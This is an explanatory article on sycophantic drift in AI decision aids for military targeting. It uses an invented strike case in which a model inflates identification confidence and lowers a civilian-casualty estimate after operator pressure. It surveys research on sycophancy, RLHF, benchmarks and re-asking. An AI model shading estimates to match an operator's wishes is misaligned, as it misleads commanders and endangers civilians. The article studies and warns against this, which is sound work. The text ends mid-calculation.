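# Sycophantic drift in AI target identification confidence and collateral damage estimates

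## The two estimates behind a strike decision, and what sycophancy would do to them

Before a military attacks a person, vehicle or building, its staff must estimate how likely the target is to be what they think it is and how many civilians the strike would harm. *Identification confidence* is the stated probability, or an equivalent score or phrase, that a person or object is the intended lawful target. The *civilian-harm estimate*, which militaries call a collateral damage estimate, is the forecast of civilian deaths, injuries and damage from the planned strike. Both estimates can come from a *decision-support system*, which is software that analyses information and gives people estimates, rankings or options, while a person authorises the strike.

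Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, tend to match what their users believe or want more than the evidence warrants, which researchers call *sycophancy*. If such a model helped produce the two estimates, an operator who plainly wanted to strike might receive a higher identification confidence or a lower civilian-harm estimate without any new evidence. That change is *sycophantic drift*. No public evidence shows a fielded targeting system doing this. The concern rests on experiments with models in other domains, reporting about how armed forces use AI, and older cases in which people shaded such estimates without AI.

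### A strike request, from nomination to approval

The following case and its numbers are invented. An intelligence analyst in an air campaign thinks a two-storey house at the edge of a town is the command post of a rocket unit. The analyst nominates the house, which means proposing it as a possible target and opening a file on it. The file contains two intercepted phone calls, a night of drone video of pickup trucks coming and going, and one informant's report. A decision-support system processes the file and gives a 75 percent probability that the house is the command post. This headquarters sends a target forward only if the probability is above 85 percent.

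*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual of targeting doctrine, describes the steps that follow a target's nomination in US practice. Intelligence agencies may vet the target, checking that it has the function analysts ascribe to it, but commanders are supposed to reserve this optional step for targets with a high risk of a mistake. A validation board then checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when the military may use force). Planners match a weapon to the target, trained staff estimate the collateral damage, and the commander approves a prioritised list. Targets found during the current day's operations require a faster response.

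The planners pick a bomb for the house, and the system forecasts seven civilian deaths, most of them next door. The local commander may approve strikes with up to five expected civilian deaths, and anything above that goes to a higher headquarters. So the request falls short on identification, and even with a better identification, the local commander could not approve it.

Late in the evening, the analyst tells the system that the team is sure this is the place and that the commander wants it gone before the next salvo, and asks it to look at the file again. The file hasn't changed since the first answer, but the system now returns 90 percent confidence and an estimate of four deaths. It explains fluently that the truck movements are typical of a command post and that the neighbours have probably left. The request meets both limits. The legal adviser and the commander open a summary with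 the new figures, and neither has seen the earlier ones or the analyst's message.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a similar division of labour in an illustrative case. The system gives analysts a ranked target list, with confidence levels, sources and a collateral damage estimate for each entry. When the target prepares to move, an analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already nearby. The available munition has a larger blast radius, so the system issues a new estimate, which the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh against the risk that the target escapes. This estimate changes because the munition has changed, whereas the one in the invented case above changed because somebody asked again.

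### The limits, and what the numbers mean

The 85 percent in the example is a *decision threshold*, the confidence level above which a target goes forward. US forces have no official number of this kind. They require *positive identification*, which is a finding with "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a lawful military target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) leaves the procedures and requirements for reaching that finding to the combatant commands, the large headquarters that run US operations.

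Lawyers disagree about how much "reasonable certainty" demands. US policy for strikes on terrorism suspects away from active war zones once required "near certainty", which public accounts treated as far stricter than the law of war. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* disputes that reading, arguing that the law itself may come close to the policy standard in the same situations. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that treating certainty as one fixed threshold does not reflect targeting practice. An output of "90 percent" is therefore more precise than the legal standard, and somebody has to decide, by rule or by habit, which figures count as reasonable. Drift is still possible, and probably harder to notice, when the system outputs a phrase such as "assessed with high confidence".

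The limit of five deaths is a *casualty cut-off*, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs higher approval or may not go ahead. The US version is the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value". The President or the Secretary of Defense sets it for each operation, and combatant commanders may set their own if neither does. US collateral damage estimation has five levels of analysis, and the fifth produces a casualty count. If the count exceeds the cut-off, the target becomes "CDE 5-High" and goes through a separate review for sensitive targets. Lowering a forecast from seven to four therefore changes both who makes the decision and the estimate that person sees.

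The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution in the same instruction that these values are not "ground truth" and that other considerations may outweigh them. They also note that positive identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates collateral damage. The analyst therefore forecasts civilian harm on the assumption that the identification is correct. If the house turns out to be a family home, the people inside are civilians whom the forecast left out. Inflated confidence in the identification hides that part of the harm even when the analyst estimates civilian harm honestly.

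A system is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the houses it rates 75 percent likely to be command posts, three in four are. Suppose the system's first answers were calibrated, and messages like the analyst's then raised its confidence from 75 to 90 percent for a hundred houses. Twenty-five of them would still not be command posts, but a commander reading 90 percent would expect only ten mistakes.

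Percentages are a poor measure of this kind of shift, because going from 50 to 60 percent takes far less evidence than going from 89 to 99. *Log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p) where p is the probability, are better because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. At 75 percent the odds are 3 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 3, about 1.10. At 90 percent the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 9, about 2.20. The analyst's message therefore moved the answer by 1.10. A new, independent report would justify that shift if it were three times as likely to turn up when the house is a command post as when it is not. The same shift would take a target already at 90 percent to about 96.

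### Three kinds of aid

Whether an aid can be sycophantic depends on what goes into it. A detector or classifier takes in sensor data, such as a frame of drone video, and returns a score for each object in it, say 0.81 for "rocket launcher". The input doesn't include the operator's words, so an eager analyst and a reluctant one get the same score when they run the same frame through the same software. A detector therefore cannot be sycophantic in the strict sense.

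People eager to find targets can still skew its results from outside. They can lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, try frame after frame until one passes, label doubtful objects as launchers in the training data, or keep whichever version of the software finds the most targets. The effect on a strike list may be just as bad, but it comes from human choices, and an investigator can ask who made them and why.

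A detector computes its score from the evidence alone, while a language model, or an image model that takes written questions, receives the evidence and the operator's words in one input and computes its answer from both. Sycophancy in the strict sense is therefore possible, because there is no guarantee that the operator's words affect only the tone of the answer. The worry extends beyond text. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers, and the tests it covers include a sycophancy benchmark for models that work on video.

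The third kind of aid is a pipeline that joins the other two. A detector scores the trucks, a database supplies the population of the street, and a language model uses both outputs, the intercepts and the analyst's messages to write the summary that the commander reads. The detector's score stays at 0.81, but in the summary the model can emphasise that score over the doubts about the informant, leave out the washing on the neighbour's roof, or turn 0.81 into "confirmed". Testing the detector alone would not reveal these problems.

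Language models are now entering military networks, which makes the second and third kinds more than hypothetical. Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System, a US military platform, has incorporated Anthropic's model Claude. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), the US Department of War announced on 1 May 2026 that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to deploy frontier AI on its classified networks. The stated aims were data synthesis, situational understanding and help with decisions, which are too broad to establish that any of these models estimates confidence in an identification or the number of civilian deaths.

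### What counts as sycophantic drift

An operator's words sometimes carry evidence that a model should use, so a change in the model's answer after the operator speaks is not always sycophancy. Ye and colleagues report a definition from Atwell and colleagues (2025), under which a model is sycophantic to the extent that it shifts toward the user's stated position more than a Bayesian-rational agent would on the same evidence. A Bayesian-rational agent is one that updates its probabilities by the rules of probability.

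Under this definition, messages about the house that might look alike in a log should affect the probability differently. "I watched the unit's commander walk in at 21:40" is a new observation and ought to raise it. "We are sure this is the place", from an analyst who has read only the file the system has already processed, ought to move it very little, since the same intercepts would otherwise count twice. A hunch from an analyst with ten years in the region is worth something, but nobody can say exactly how much. Ye and colleagues concede that the Bayesian definition leaves open what the rational baseline should be, so small shifts will often be ambiguous. The commander's wish to have the house gone should not change the probability, because it is no evidence about who is inside.

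Ye and colleagues define sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs, without assuming that the model intends anything.

Drift can occur on three time scales. The shortest is a single conversation, in which the estimate shifts under pressure from an operator. Ye and colleagues describe experiments in which models soften a correct assessment over successive turns without reversing it in any single reply. A longer scale runs across model updates. If operators rate the answers they receive, and developers train the next version on those ratings, the new version may return a higher confidence than the old one for the same file, before any operator has pushed back. The longest scale is a campaign. Over weeks, the standing instructions, saved notes and past approvals that a system draws on may accumulate signs that its users want targets, and estimates may gradually rise or fall in response even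 though the model stays the same. A single transcript can reveal only drift within a conversation, because the other two kinds affect the estimate before the conversation starts.

An estimate is sycophantic if, given the same evidence, it would have been different had the operator seemed to want something else. Many bad estimates are ordinary errors instead. If a map predates a new school, for example, the civilian-harm estimate will be too low for every operator, whether keen or reluctant to strike.

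*Automation bias* is a fault in the person. The Australian National University, in a submission to the United Nations, describes it as the tendency to accept computer-generated outputs without question. It can occur without sycophancy, and the reverse is also true, since an operator may trust an honest system too much or check everything a sycophantic one produces. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list sycophancy among technical failures and automation bias among institutional ones. The two would be worse together, because the system would return the operator's own hunch as a percentage, and an operator who trusts machines too much would take it for a second opinion.

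It is also not drift when a commander openly accepts more risk. The commander in the example could leave the estimates at 75 percent and seven deaths, lower the threshold, and ask the higher headquarters for permission. US doctrine leaves room for that kind of judgement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that vetting responses do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target, and that their purpose is to clarify risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". Such a decision may be wrong or even unlawful, but an identifiable person is responsible for it, and the record shows what that person knew. With drift, the limits stay the same and the estimates change until they fall within them. The strike is then recorded as routine and within the rules, and the commander may sincerely believe that it was.

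Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but the experts differed widely over which behaviours count as sycophancy. Benchmark results also depend on which behaviour is tested. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on one built around personal advice. A developer's assurance that a model scores low on sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about whether it would skew a casualty forecast to please its user.

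Researchers have also paid less attention to the subtler failures that might matter most in a targeting aid, such as a summary that fails to mention the neighbours. Of the 70 papers in the review, 44 deal with models that openly contradict a correct answer to suit a user's error, and only 11 deal with subtler failures on checkable facts, such as leaving a false premise uncorrected.

### Who has raised the concern

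*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) is the fullest academic treatment of the subject. Kwik, a researcher in international law who works on the military use of AI, defines sycophancy as the tendency of AI to align its outputs with the user's views or preferences even when those views are wrong. He applies the idea to AI that supports decisions in targeting and other planning. He predicts that sycophantic aids would worsen officers' existing cognitive biases in the short term and lead whole organisations to trust the aids too much in the long term. In its announcement of “Digital yes-men” (2025), the Asser Institute, where Kwik works, gives the example of an assistant that tells an officer a military objective is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. Such an error could kill people without changing any numerical estimate. Kwik calls the paper an initial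 perspective and presents its main claims as theory.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways come closest to naming this problem. Among the ways a decision-support system could depart from its operators' intent, they list "downplaying collateral damage estimates when accurate reporting would complicate mission objectives". They add that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover decision-support systems. They say that experimenters have observed the failure modes on their list in frontier models, and that these could plausibly affect military systems. Their collateral damage example illustrates what sycophancy might look like in a headquarters, but they report no experiment on such an estimate.

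On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, called the tendency of AI models to cater to their users a "severe threat" at a time when the military relies more on automated systems (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). It argued that sycophantic models could distort assessments and ignore alternatives, validating choices that commanders had already made. It expected this to lead to more tactical and strategic miscalculation, and to more losses and collateral damage.

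These are all warnings, and none reports an observed case of a fielded system raising an identification confidence or lowering a civilian-harm estimate to suit its operator. A Dutch institute, an American policy memo and a Chinese military newspaper all raised much the same concern, which gives it some weight, but less than three separate findings would, because all three warnings are based on how general-purpose models already behave elsewhere.

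## How an operator's eagerness gets into a model's answer

In the invented case of the house, one message from the analyst moved the system's answer from 75 to 90 percent. Researchers have measured similar shifts in general-purpose language models on exam questions, logic puzzles, health claims and forecasts of how conversations will end. None of these experiments used a targeting system, so they help explain how such a shift could arise in one, but not how often it would.

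*Signalled eagerness* is anything in the wording, task, feedback or context that shows the operator wants the strike to go ahead. A model responds to such a signal only if its training has given it a tendency to. One well-studied source of that tendency is the training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Training that rewards agreement

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then ask human raters to compare pairs of answers, train a second model (the *reward model*) to score answers as the raters would, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters favour answers that agree with the person asking, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the language model learns to agree more often.

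In early evidence for this, Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities (recounted in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). The behaviour became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o that critics condemned for mirroring users' sentiments (Wang, Li and colleagues, *When Truth Is Overridden*, 2025). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the 2026 paper by Shapira and colleagues, cites an OpenAI account that attributes regressions in behaviour to overweighting short-term preference signals in training.

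They contribute a mathematical account of how a small bias in the raters grows. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer y by e^(βr(y)) and rescales the results so they sum to one, where r(y) is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Agreement with a user's mistake becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average weight e^(βr) than correcting ones.

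Suppose, with invented figures, that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55 of 100 comparisons. Under the standard model of such comparisons, the reward gap is the log-odds of that preference, ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Suppose also that the model agreed with the mistake 20 percent of the time before this stage, that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another, and that β is 5. The odds of agreement then rise from 0.25 to about 0.68, which doubles the probability to 40 percent. Training has little effect on a model that already corrects the mistake nearly every time, but it can raise agreement more when the model is less settled, as with an ambiguous house.

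Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models have this bias. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. So preference training pushed towards correction on most of these prompts. An operator has no practical way to tell whether a given target file resembles the prompts where agreement rose or the ones where it fell.

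### Wording that states the conclusion

An operator signals eagerness most plainly by stating an opinion. Wang and colleagues gave seven small open models multiple-choice exam questions, each preceded by a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B." The models chose that answer 63.7 percent of the time on average, with rates from 46.6 to 95.1 percent across models. The rate was lower when the sentence began with "They believe" instead.

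The researchers also tracked which answer two of the models favoured at successive layers of the network. Llama 3.1 8B normally came to favour the correct answer in the later layers. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the model formed no strong preference for the correct answer, and from about the nineteenth layer it favoured the user's answer. An opinion can therefore change how a model reaches its answer as well as how politely it phrases that answer.

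Analysts usually give reasons along with their opinions, and bad reasons can mislead a model more than a bare claim. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares three ways of adding a wrong suggestion to a problem, and finds that they cut average performance by 11, 7 and 34 percent. Some of the strongest models tested, including DeepSeek V3.2, became highly vulnerable when the suggestion came with a misleading justification written by a model. An analyst who pastes in an earlier AI summary that argues for the command post would be giving the model a similar kind of justification.

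The operator need not state the opinion explicitly. An operator who asks "Why did the unit move its command post to this house?" instead of "What is this house used for?" has already told the model that the house is a command post.

### Tasks that presuppose the conclusion

An operator who tells a model to "write the justification for this strike" hasn't asked it whether the house is a command post. The model must either write as though it were one or interrupt the task to say that this is uncertain. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *premise endorsement* for accepting a flawed assumption and building on it.

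*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how strongly models do this. The researchers started with 349 propositions in seven areas, including nutrition and health, history, politics and the paranormal. One was that daily social media use raises adolescents' anxiety and depression scores by more than a stated amount. For each proposition, two language models wrote roughly 32 realistic user messages, written as if by a believer, a sceptic or someone with no view. Of the 11,172 messages, 6,944 were conversational, in which the user generally wanted an answer, and 4,228 were instructional, in which the user assigned a task such as drafting an email or a memo. The researchers sent all of them to 18 models.

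The two language models that had written the messages also acted as judges. They estimated v, the probability that the user seemed to assign to the proposition, and c, the probability that the answer expressed. To put ordinary prose on this scale, the judges considered a ticket that pays one dollar if the proposition is true, and estimated what a person who sincerely wrote those words would think a fair price for it. For each model and proposition, Botas and colleagues then fitted a line:

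logit(c) = α + β · logit(v) + ε

Here logit(p) is the log-odds of p, and ε is the scatter around the line. The intercept α captures how much the model supports the proposition in its answers regardless of who is asking. The coefficient β is the *deference slope*, the change in the model's expressed log-odds for each unit change in the user's apparent log-odds. The Pander Score is the average of these slopes, weighted by the number of usable messages for each proposition and multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that, on average, the model's log-odds do not shift with the user's, and a score of 20 means they shift a fifth as far.

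The researchers tried to keep real evidence out of the messages. They chose propositions on which users were unlikely to know anything the model did not, told the models writing the messages to add no evidence, and discarded the roughly 1.6 percent of messages in which either of two judges found substantive new evidence. They also kept only messages for which two judges were both at least 90 percent certain that a good answer had to engage with the truth. This removed tasks such as debate practice, where the user needs a one-sided text.

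The table gives the scores of four leading models as of August 2026. The last two columns apply each slope to the house, in a case where the system starts at 75 percent and the analyst goes from seeming neutral to seeming 90 percent sure without adding evidence.

| Model | Conversational score | Instructional score | 75% becomes, in conversation | 75% becomes, under instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
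| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 | 75% | 82% |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 | 80% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 | 81% | 93% |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 | 85% | 93% |

Three of the four instructional slopes would put the house past the invented headquarters' 85 percent threshold. None of the conversational slopes would, though GLM-5.2's would come within half a point. These are illustrations, not forecasts, because the slopes are averages over quite different subjects.

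All 18 models scored higher on instructions than in conversation, with instructional scores ranging from +12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +84 for Grok-4-1-fast. This matters for military staff because so much of their work is drafting. An analyst who asks for a nomination summary, or a planner who asks for a strike justification, is unlikely to ask again whether the house is a command post, because the task is based on the assumption that it is. The people who receive the document then read it as an assessment.

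Botas and colleagues give the medical equivalent, in which a doctor states that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge. If the symptoms suggest otherwise, the model should say so in the report. It can do this without refusing the task. In one of their examples, the user asked for signage containing an exaggerated health figure. Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one. A model writing a strike justification could likewise state that the identification depends heavily on one informant.

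The scores cover only single exchanges in English, each with one message and one answer on a general claim about the world. The judges read the support expressed in prose, so a model asked for a percentage might behave differently. The instructional messages are also not rewritten versions of the conversational ones, so some of the gap between the two scores may come from other differences between the messages.

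The ranking of models is more reliable than the size of any score. With GPT-5.4-mini as the only judge, every instructional score was 6 to 34 points higher than with Gemini 3 Flash. The judges' readings of the answers correlated at 0.77 with the median human reading. A low score alone doesn't show that a model is good, because a model that ignored everything its users said, including evidence, would score 0. Later versions of these models need their own tests.

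### Repeated challenge and re-asking

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond when a user keeps pushing an answer. Eight current models, with extended reasoning switched off, first answered a question that was asked without an opinion. Over three more turns, the user pressed the same answer on them in increasingly direct words. When the question had a known answer, the user pressed a wrong one.

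On plain facts, the models ended up with the user's answer in only 1.3 percent of conversations, which is far better than the small models did in the exam-question experiment. They adopted the user's claim more often on logic puzzles, especially when it was hard to check. The rate was 6.4 percent when a single clue refuted the claim and 48 percent when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues.

Most of these concessions came from models that could not solve the puzzle. On the harder puzzle questions, models gave way in 3.5 percent of conversations about items they could solve reliably and in 35.5 percent of those about items they could not. When Yang and colleagues then ran two of the models at maximum reasoning, those models stopped conceding on puzzles.

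More reasoning is unlikely to help as much with an identification. A puzzle contains everything needed to refute a wrong answer, but two intercepts, a night of video and an informant's report may not be enough to establish what the house is. On questions with no checkable answer, behaviour varied widely between models. When the user pressed for an exact value of something unknowable, Claude Sonnet 5 never asserted one, but Gemini 3 Flash did in 35.6 percent of conversations. More reasoning did not reliably help on such questions. It cut the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed users' personal choices from 44.2 to 25.2 percent, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rate stayed at about 90 percent.

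An operator can affect a model's answer without being insistent. Eighty-four percent of the concessions that lasted to the end of a conversation first appeared after the first push. Plain repetition worked slightly better than appeals to authority, other fallacies or appeals to emotion. These added nothing, perhaps because they were stock phrases, unlike the problem-specific justifications in the dice study. A log of a distorted estimate might therefore contain one mild sentence from the analyst and no argument.

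Repeated pressure can still make a model more likely to give way. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three small models gave way more often after several rounds of stated opinion than after one. Pushback that named no alternative answer had less effect than a single stated opinion on two of the models and about the same effect on the third. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a model that corrects the myth that swimming after a meal causes dangerous cramps, holds its position through three rounds of pushback, and then yields.

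An analyst can also get the number they want without expressing any view, by running the same request again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file can produce different figures. If one run in ten puts the house above 85 percent, the chance of at least one such answer is 41 percent in five runs and 65 percent in ten. No single answer is sycophantic, because the request doesn't reveal what the analyst wants, but the analyst introduces bias by keeping the answer that suits them.

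Shapira and colleagues analyse the same procedure, called *best-of-N* selection, with a reward model choosing the answer. Here the analyst chooses, by keeping the highest figure. The highest of N independent answers falls, on average, at the N/(N+1) quantile of the answers the model would give, so the highest of five is at about the 83rd percentile. If the analyst records only that answer in the file, the commander has no way to know about the other four. Asking again within one conversation adds pressure to selection, because the model's input now includes the answer the analyst did not accept.

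### A commander's information and a commander's wish

The main objection to this is that the commander may know something the model does not, perhaps from a source too sensitive to put in the file or from years of experience of how this enemy hides its headquarters. A model that cannot settle a question might reasonably give weight to a person who sounds sure, and the puzzle results fit that explanation as well as they fit flattery.

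Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They asked models for probabilities under three conditions:

- *No opinion.* The model sees the case and the evidence.
- *A third party's opinion.* The prompt adds that a named person believes a certain outcome will occur.
- *The user's opinion.* The same sentence now begins with "I".

Comparing the model's answer when it is given no opinion with its answer when it is given a third party's opinion shows how much anybody's view moves it. Atwell and colleagues attribute to sycophancy only the further change that occurs when the same opinion is presented as the user's own, since the evidence and the content of the opinion stay the same. They measure this change as logit(P with the user's opinion) − logit(P with the third party's opinion).

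The tasks were forecasting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. When the models were asked directly for a probability, the estimate from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, shifted by −0.08 when the opinion came from a third party and by a further 0.62 when it came from the user. GPT-4o mini's estimate shifted by 0.32 and then 0.08, so about four-fifths of its total shift would have occurred whoever gave the opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5's shifted by 0.08 and then 0.07. The extra shift for the user was statistically significant in all three models. A test that compared only the first and last conditions would have made GPT-4o mini look much more sycophantic than this method does.

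The split can understate or overstate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning one outsider's opinion may hint at the user's own leaning, in which case the third-party step includes some sycophancy. A commander may also know more than a stranger with a common first name, in which case some of the user's extra effect is reasonable. A version for targeting would have to attribute the third-party opinion to another officer with the same rank and access to intelligence.

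The exam-question experiment counts against the objection, at least for small models. If models agreed with users because users might know better, they should agree with experts more than with novices. Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced experts, and this changed each model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points. Deference that varies so little with expertise is a poor way to get a commander's knowledge into an estimate.

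Two messages about the house show the difference. In the first, the commander reports that a surveillance team saw two antenna masts go up behind the house an hour ago. The sighting is not in the file. Suppose that such masts would appear at 60 percent of command posts and 10 percent of other houses. Bayes' rule, which gives the updated probability, then yields

(0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25) ≈ 0.95.

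The system should move to about 95 percent, and staying at 75 would be a mistake. Li and colleagues' rule supports the same conclusion. They count a response as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer less grounded in evidence or less independent. The masts may satisfy the first two conditions but not the third.

In the second message, the commander writes that the whole team is satisfied and wants the house destroyed tonight. The team has read the same file as the system. Suppose the team would say this about 90 percent of such houses that are command posts and 80 percent of those that are not. The odds rise by a factor of 0.90/0.80, from 3 to about 3.4, which gives a probability of 77 percent. If the system returns 90 percent, its log-odds have risen by 1.10, of which the message justifies 0.12 and the other 0.98 is deference.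 The likelihoods are invented, and real staff would dispute them, but the dispute would be about antenna masts and their own habits.

The hard case is a commander who says only, "I can't tell you how I know, but this is the place." Suppose the secret source would justify tripling the odds. If the system triples them because the commander sounds certain, its estimate rises from 75 to 90 percent. The commander, taking that estimate as independent, then adds the source's information and arrives at 96 percent, having counted the same evidence twice. It would be safer for the system to answer from the file alone and say so, and for the commander to add what the file lacks and take responsibility for it. A commander's private knowledge is therefore a reason to record a separate judgement, but it does little to justify a higher figure from the system.

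Deference can also improve an estimate by accident. Atwell and colleagues compared the models' answers with what Bayes' rule would give from the models' own stated probabilities. The user's opinion usually increased the error when a model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence, and usually reduced it when the model had reacted too weakly. So an eager analyst might push an overcautious system closer to the truth, while a reluctant analyst with the same file would push it further away.

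### Drift without pressure, and retraining on accepted answers

A model's stated confidence can change during a conversation even when the user expresses no view. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three models factual and open-ended questions, then sent four neutral follow-ups, such as a request to elaborate. Stated confidence did not change on the factual questions. On the open-ended ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 9.4 percentage points over five turns, GPT-5.2's rose by 2.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed.

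The study used 15 questions per model, only five of them open-ended, so these figures are uncertain. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, went from 0.36 to 0.20, 0.48, 0.06 and 0.63 over the five turns, which is too erratic to establish a trend. The experiment also does not show drift towards what a user wants, because its users wanted no particular answer. It still suggests that a figure in a targeting log may change over a long exchange without any pressure, so the right comparison is with a neutral exchange of the same length.

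An operator's eagerness affects a model's answers most slowly through the training of later versions. A headquarters might keep the summaries that its operators accepted and use them to train the next version, which would make acceptance the reward, in the terms that Shapira and colleagues use. If operators accept confident summaries more readily than doubtful ones, the training data will contain too many confident ones, and the new model will learn to write them even when no analyst has indicated a preference.

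The researchers also conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the prompt's mistake will tend to reward agreement with it. An analyst who accepts or rejects answers to their own requests is in that position. The researchers did not test this, and the case for this route remains an inference from how preference training works.

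In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) deliberately trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to be sycophantic. The model received a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for language that sounded certain. Despite the paper's title, calibration hardly changed when Sahoo tested the model on 1,000 exam questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.103, against 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a version trained on correct answers. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a difference from the original model at least this large about 38 percent of the time (p = 0.38).

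This result leaves open whether training on accepted answers would be harmless or would cause drift. The training was short, and the model resisted it from the start, correcting the planted error in two of three sample prompts examined beforehand. The exam questions contained no user opinion, so the experiment measured whether the model had become overconfident in general. A model could pass that test and still give too high a figure when the prompt revealed the operator's wishes.

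## How identification confidence is produced and how it can be pushed up

The analyst in the case of the house received a single figure, 75 percent, but it takes several steps to produce such a number. A detector scores what a sensor has recorded, and people or software combine that score with other intelligence and with an estimate of how common such targets are. A person or a language model then writes up the result. Fielded systems may merge or skip some of these steps.

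An operator's words can affect only some of the steps. In a second invented case, a rocket unit hides 25 launchers among 10,000 other vehicles in a district, and a drone films a truck parked under trees.

### The detector's score

The detector returns 0.81 for "rocket launcher". If it is calibrated, about 81 of every 100 objects with that score are launchers. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that calibration often fails when detectors are used outside the conditions they were trained in. Scores may be too high or too low, and the error can vary with the type of object, its size and the region. The standard corrections rely on labelled examples from the conditions where the detector is being used, and a force may not have these in a new area.

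A detector's confidence can be too low when the target is small. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) deals with infrared images from drones, in which a person covers 0.09 percent of the frame on average. On a target of 4 by 12 pixels, a box drawn two pixels off can miss half the target. A common training method counts such a detection as wrong and lowers its confidence, even though the box is visibly on the person. An operator who complains that infrared confidence always reads low may therefore be right.

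Detector thresholds don't transfer reliably either. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that tuning a threshold on familiar road scenes does not guarantee the same rate of missed objects in new conditions. In one study it discusses, most errors on unfamiliar scenes were misses. These are ordinary errors rather than sycophantic drift, and they often make the system less confident than it should be.

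The operator's words cannot change this score. The same is true when a fixed classifier scores people from records about them, as Israel's Lavender system reportedly did.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the detector flags 80 percent of launchers and only 1 percent of other vehicles. In this district it raises 20 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher:

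(0.80 × 25) / (0.80 × 25 + 0.01 × 10,000) = 20/120 ≈ 17 percent.

Five in six of the detector's alarms are false because ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers 400 to one, even though the detector wrongly flags only one ordinary vehicle in a hundred. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 99 percent of its alarms would be correct.

The same problem affects the score of 0.81. If the developers calibrated the detector on that balanced test, 0.81 is evidence of about 4.3 to 1 in favour of a launcher. In a district where the starting odds are 1 to 400, that evidence gives a probability of about 1 percent. The average probability over all alarms is higher because most launchers score well above 0.81. A summary that reports "81 percent" for the truck would be badly wrong even if nobody had pressed for a higher figure.

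Published accuracy figures can lead to this mistake. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) trained a model that handles both images and text to name 11 types of object, mostly military vehicles, in radar images. It was about 98 percent accurate on a test with 194 to 274 images of each type and no images of anything else. This is good evidence that the model can tell a T-72 tank from a howitzer, but the test did not measure how often it would mistake a farm lorry for a launcher.

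### Combining the score with other intelligence

The detector's alarm has raised the odds on the truck from 1 to 400 to 1 to 5. Suppose a radio intercept then places one of the rocket unit's transmitters beside it, and that such an intercept is 20 times as likely beside a launcher as beside any other vehicle. The odds become 4 to 1, or 80 percent. In log-odds, the calculation is a sum:

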